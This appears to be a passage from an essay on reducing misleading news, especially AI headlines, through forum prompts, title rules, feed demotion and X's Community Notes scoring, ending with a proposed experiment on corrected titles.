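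*Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* (Matias, 2023) tested whether a prompt would get Reddit readers to check news stories. From December 2016 to February 2017, software randomly assigned 1,104 discussions to one of three groups. In one group, it pinned a comment encouraging readers to look for further evidence and post links to it. In another, the comment also suggested downvoting unreliable articles, which lowers their score. The control group had no pinned comment.

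Both prompts made readers' comments more likely to include a link to outside evidence. The subreddit received about 494 comments a day on stories from these sites, and Matias estimates that the simpler prompt could lead to links in 27 more of them.

That estimate seems to assume the number of comments stays the same. But discussions with the simpler prompt had an average of 12 comments, compared with 61 in the control group. If 10% of comments normally include evidence and the prompt raises this to 15.5%, the average control discussion would have about six such comments, while the average prompted one would have fewer than two. A few very busy discussions may explain much of the gap, but a higher rate of fact-checking doesn't necessarily mean more fact-checking of each story.

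Matias had worried that the extra comments would make Reddit's algorithm treat unreliable stories as popular and promote them. The preregistered test found no clear effect on ranking. A later exploratory analysis checked positions every four minutes and adjusted for other prompted stories in the same list. It found that the simpler prompt lowered stories by up to 25 places out of 300. Reddit's first page usually shows fewer than ten stories, so a drop of that size could hide a story from most readers.

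The ranking result needs to be replicated, because it comes from only 516 articles and an analysis that Matias chose after the planned one found nothing. It is also odd that the prompt to downvote had no clear effect on ranking, although vote scores fell with both prompts.

Moving a story down the page makes readers better informed only if the story was misleading. The moderators listed whole sites, so an accurate *Daily Mail* report would have received the same prompt as an inaccurate one. Matias did not assess the quality of the links or ask readers what they believed.

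*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports experiments in which researchers encouraged people to search online about false or misleading articles. Searching could make people more likely to believe the articles. This risk may be greater on the day a company launches an AI model, when most search results could repeat the company's own figures.

### Posted rules on r/science

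*Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2019) describes an earlier experiment on whether posting a community's rules changes how people behave. The 29-day trial ran in 2016 on r/science, which then had 13.5 million subscribers, and covered 2,190 discussions of journal articles. In a random selection of these discussions, software pinned a message saying that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, medical advice and off-topic comments.

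The moderators changed their settings so that they couldn't see which discussions had the message. Otherwise they might have judged comments differently in those discussions.

Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* reports that, without the message, 52.5% of comments from first-time commenters on r/science followed the rules. The message raised this share by about 8 percentage points and increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70% on average.

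Moderators may still have had more comments to remove. For every 100 newcomer comments that discussions would attract without the message, about 47 would break the rules. With the message, the same discussions would attract 170 newcomer comments, of which about 67 would break the rules.

Matias could not tell whether the message made people behave better or attracted people who would have behaved well anyway. The difference may not matter much to a forum that wants better discussions.

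The experiment measured participation and rule-following rather than accuracy. A polite, relevant comment can still repeat an exaggerated headline. Removing jokes might make it easier to find a comment that explains a study's limits, but the experiment did not test this.

### What an original-title rule preserves

Forums can also control headlines. Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, tells users in its guidelines to "use the original title, unless it is misleading or linkbait". It also asks them to link to the original source and to remove unnecessary numbers from titles, so that "10 Ways To Do X" becomes "How To Do X".

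When a title is misleading, moderators look for an accurate, neutral phrase in the article to replace it. A moderator who posts as dang says they write a title of their own only about once a week. Some subreddits ban edited titles, and some attach labels such as "misleading title". Fedecan's *Post Title Standards*, a draft rule for online communities, lets people add clarifying details to the original title.

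These rules stop people from adding their own spin, but a strict version also preserves the publisher's. It would let someone post Berkeley's press release under its original headline about AI eroding persistence, but not under the fairer "People solve slightly fewer problems just after losing AI help."

The exception on Hacker News would help if a moderator noticed the exaggeration and the article contained a better phrase. But the paper behind Berkeley's press release also uses "erodes", so a moderator could take a phrase from the paper and still end up with an exaggerated title. Linking to the original source might help more, because the paper's title leaves out the claim about ten minutes.

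Title rules also can't settle which of two accurate headlines people should see. The 100% and 70% headlines about GPT-6.2 Astra could both be original titles, so readers' first impressions would depend on which article someone posted and how people voted.

Hacker News ranks posts partly by votes, but it also takes account of users' flags and demotes overheated discussions. A story about AI risk could therefore drop down the page because people are arguing about it, even if its title is accurate.

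Nobody seems to have published a test of whether title rules make readers' beliefs more accurate. The Hacker News guidelines mention AI only to ban comments that AI has written or edited.

### Asking people to open the article

In 2020, Twitter began asking some users whether they wanted to open an article before sharing it. The company reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that the number opening an article before sharing it rose by 33%. Some people decided not to share an article after opening it.

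These are relative increases. On Facebook, about a quarter of shares came from people who had clicked the link. If the same were true on Twitter, a 33% increase would raise the proportion to only about a third.

Twitter measured whether people opened articles, but not what they understood. Reading helps only if the article corrects the headline, and TecStudio's article about Astra's 100% score, for example, did not mention the adapter.

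### Showing people fewer unreliable sources

Platforms can also make some posts less visible, as Facebook did with clickbait in 2016. No published experiment seems to have tested whether demoting clickbait made people's beliefs more accurate. The closest evidence comes from a test that reduced the visibility of posts from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation.

In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut exposure to untrustworthy sources in users' feeds by about 70%. The experiment ran for three months around the 2020 US election, with more than 15,000 consenting participants. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), the researchers found no significant effect on any of ten preregistered outcomes, which covered false beliefs, polarisation, trust in the media and attitudes to the election. The result was the same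 among people who had previously seen the most content from these sources.

One likely reason is that most people saw few of these posts to begin with. Untrustworthy sources made up 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. The experiment reduced average daily views of their content from 5.6 to 2.6 on Facebook, so the news that the typical participant saw can't have changed much.

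Meta paid some of the study's costs, and several researchers were current or former Meta employees, although the lead academics had the final say over the paper. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a misinformation researcher warns that technology companies could use the findings to excuse themselves. The findings don't justify that, because the study tested a reduction in exposure to untrustworthy sources while Meta was still penalising them. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show what would happen if the penalties ended.

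The experiment also provides little evidence about AI headlines. It counted a source as untrustworthy only if the source had at least two strikes from Meta, based on fact-checkers' ratings. Many misleading AI headlines come from universities and established news outlets, which would rarely meet that standard.

Changing whose posts appear in a feed may matter more. In *The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) used an app to hide political leaders' posts from randomly chosen X users. They report that this made the users less susceptible to misinformation and less likely to share content from unreliable sources. Prominent people also spread false claims about AI, as OpenAI's Kevin Weil did about the Erdős problems. But hiding executives' posts would also hide their accurate announcements.

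### How community notes work

X lets volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta adopted a similar system in the United States in 2025, when it stopped paying outside fact-checkers there.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the main formula X uses to predict how a person will rate a note:

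Predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last part of the formula accounts for people's tendency to like notes that match their views. If only people on one side like a note, the formula attributes most of their support to viewpoint and gives the note a low helpfulness score. To appear publicly, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass some further checks.

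X also makes it hard for a note to pass with only a few ratings. In effect, every note starts with about nine ratings that say it isn't helpful:

Helpfulness = average support × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 9)

Average support here is adjusted for raters' generosity and viewpoint. A note with average support of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, because 0.6 × 18 ÷ 27 = 0.40. One with average support of 0.5 needs 36. The need for many ratings makes it harder for a few friends to push a note through, but it also delays good notes on posts that few volunteers see.

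Only about 9% of notes on X appear publicly, on average 26 hours after the post. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had met every main requirement except the helpfulness score. About a third would have passed if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Many never get those ratings because volunteers move on to newer posts.

### Speed, reach and resharing

Community notes reduce resharing once they appear. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts on X from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a public note. They estimated what would have happened to each of those 6,757 posts without the note by combining similar posts that had no public note.

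| Time from post to note | Fall in reposts after the note appeared | Fall in reposts over the post's life |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| All noted posts | 46.1% | 11.6% |

Roughly three-quarters of the reposts happened before a note appeared, so the overall effect is only about a quarter as large as the effect after that point. The slowest notes may even have drawn attention to old posts, since views and replies grew faster than expected after those notes appeared.

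Notes had a smaller effect on views than on reposts. They reduced views by 13.5% after they appeared and by 5.5% over a post's life. Most people who would have seen a misleading post therefore still saw it, many before it had a note.

Studies of the whole platform find less benefit than studies of posts that received notes. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes two analyses by the same team. One found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61%, and the other found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both could be right if notes work well on the posts that get them but most misleading posts get none or get one too late.

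Recent checks suggest that Community Notes coverage is still poor. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found no note on 93.1% of the false midterm election claims it examined on X, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). On Instagram, notes covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked, according to Mantzarlis's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026). Neither figure measures coverage of all misinformation, because volunteers may have covered false posts that these fact-checkers didn't examine.

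Meta says that more than 200 million people in the United States saw a Community Note in July 2026. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, argues that such figures are a poor measure of effectiveness. They count everyone who saw a note, including any who ignored it or had already believed and shared the post.

AI systems have increased the number of Community Notes on X. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers' AI systems propose notes, though volunteers still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes shown each day has grown by 86% since then. They work on Community Notes at X's owner, SpaceXAI, and their AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026.

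*Better with Experience* (2026), which studied notes on health posts, separates the wait for someone to write a note from the wait for enough people to rate it. AI can shorten the first wait by writing notes faster, but the second depends on volunteers.

AI news also creates a conflict of interest. SpaceXAI's note writer runs on versions of Grok, the company's own AI model, and it could propose notes on posts about competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The volunteers who rate notes offer some protection, but they can rate only notes that have been proposed.

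### Whether notes change beliefs

Someone may not want to share a post with a correction attached but still believe its claim. Experiments in which participants report their beliefs are therefore more informative than repost counts, although they usually take place outside the platform.

*Trust the crowd* reports that crowdsourced fact-checks reduced people's confidence in false claims about homelessness as much as expert ones did. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* cites an experiment in which people who saw notes were better at identifying misleading posts. It also cites one in which notes worked better than links to related news articles against positive rumours, but worse against negative ones. If the same is true of claims about AI, notes might be more useful against hype than against exaggerated warnings, but nobody seems to have tested this.

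*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) cites evidence that notes also lead to angrier replies and can bring attention and followers to the accounts they correct. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared people whose posts had received public notes with people whose posts had only proposed notes, and found no detectable reduction in the first group's later misleading posts.

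Notes suit emphasis frames better than true-or-false labels do, because they can supply missing context, such as the test setup behind Astra's 100% score.

The rating system may be less well suited to notes about AI. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* points out that X's formula assumes a single measure can describe how people disagree. Left-wing and right-wing raters could agree on a note about AI even if people who expect catastrophe and people who dismiss the risk did not. X might then treat the note as having broad support when only one side of the AI debate supported it.

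### Biased moderators and unlabelled posts

Moderators may more easily spot exaggeration in headlines they dislike. On a forum for AI enthusiasts, they might correct "AI cannot reason" within minutes and leave "AI solves ten unsolved problems" alone. Some titles would then be more accurate, but readers would get a more lopsided view of AI overall.

Asking the public to flag posts or rate notes doesn't remove the problem. *Needs More Ratings* cites research showing that volunteers disproportionately flag posts they disagree with. It also cites simulations in which a coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters could block helpful notes.

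Attempts to fix this can create new weaknesses. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its ratings are at least as strong as those of several notes that X has already published. Applied to past data, this rule would have published many more notes. One account could block only 5.6% of the notes it targeted, compared with 24.4% under the current system. But five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their targeted notes published, up from 4.0%.

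A small forum could require two moderators with different views on AI to agree on each title correction. It could also publish every correction, so users could check whether the moderators correct hopeful and alarming headlines equally often.

The r/worldnews software looked for new posts every minute and could add its prompt almost immediately because the prompt was not specific to the story. A useful correction to an AI headline takes longer because someone has to read the study. Moderators could begin with a general prompt and replace it once they have checked the facts.

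Readers may also assume that a post without a warning is true, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Slaughter and colleagues could not test this with their data. How far readers should trust posts without notes depends on how many misleading posts get them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI posts are misleading and 20 of those have notes. Of the 980 posts without notes, 180 are misleading, or about 18%, so the lack of a note is weak evidence that a post is accurate. If 180 of the misleading posts had notes instead, only 20 of the other 820 posts would be misleading, or about 2%.

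Readers may assume that moderators have checked most posts when they have checked only a few. Platforms could reduce this risk by telling users how few posts moderators have checked, or by also marking posts that moderators have found accurate. Correcting a title without adding a label avoids the problem, but readers then can't see that a moderator has intervened.

### A test of corrected titles on AI posts

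A forum could test directly whether correcting AI headlines improves readers' beliefs. It would need to control its own software, as Hacker News does, because Reddit doesn't let moderators edit titles. The test could work like this:

1. The forum selects posts about AI studies or test results that anyone can look up. The selection includes headlines that understate what AI can do as well as ones that exaggerate it.
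2. Two moderators with different views on AI agree on a corrected title and write a multiple-choice question about the finding. If they can't agree, they leave the post out.
3. The software randomly shows each reader either the original title or the corrected one, and keeps showing that reader the same version.
4. A few hours later, it puts the question to a random sample of people who had the post on their screen, whether or not they opened it.

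For Berkeley's press release, the question could be "What did the study find about people who had used AI for ten minutes?" The answer choices might include a lasting loss of persistence, slightly worse results just after losing the AI, and no difference. The corrected title would almost give away the right answer, so the forum should also ask something readers have to infer, such as how likely it is that the researchers tested people again a week later. It could grade those estimates with the Brier score.

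Some questions should have answers that make AI, or its dangers, sound impressive, so that general distrust doesn't earn a high score.

If about half of readers choose the correct answer, the test would need roughly 1,600 responses for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. The forum could realistically collect that many from forty posts with 80 responses each, though it would need somewhat more if the same people answered several times.

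*Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (Wertz, Babińska and colleagues, 2026) reports 48 field studies that measured beliefs among ordinary social media users. The studies used Instagram advertisements to give people who don't follow the news verified information on subjects such as climate change and vaccines.

The forum should record clicks and votes separately from answers, because a corrected title could attract fewer readers and still leave more people with an accurate belief. Readers in both groups would see the same comments, and any that mentioned the correction would make the titles' effects look smaller. The forum should therefore also report results for people who never opened the discussion.
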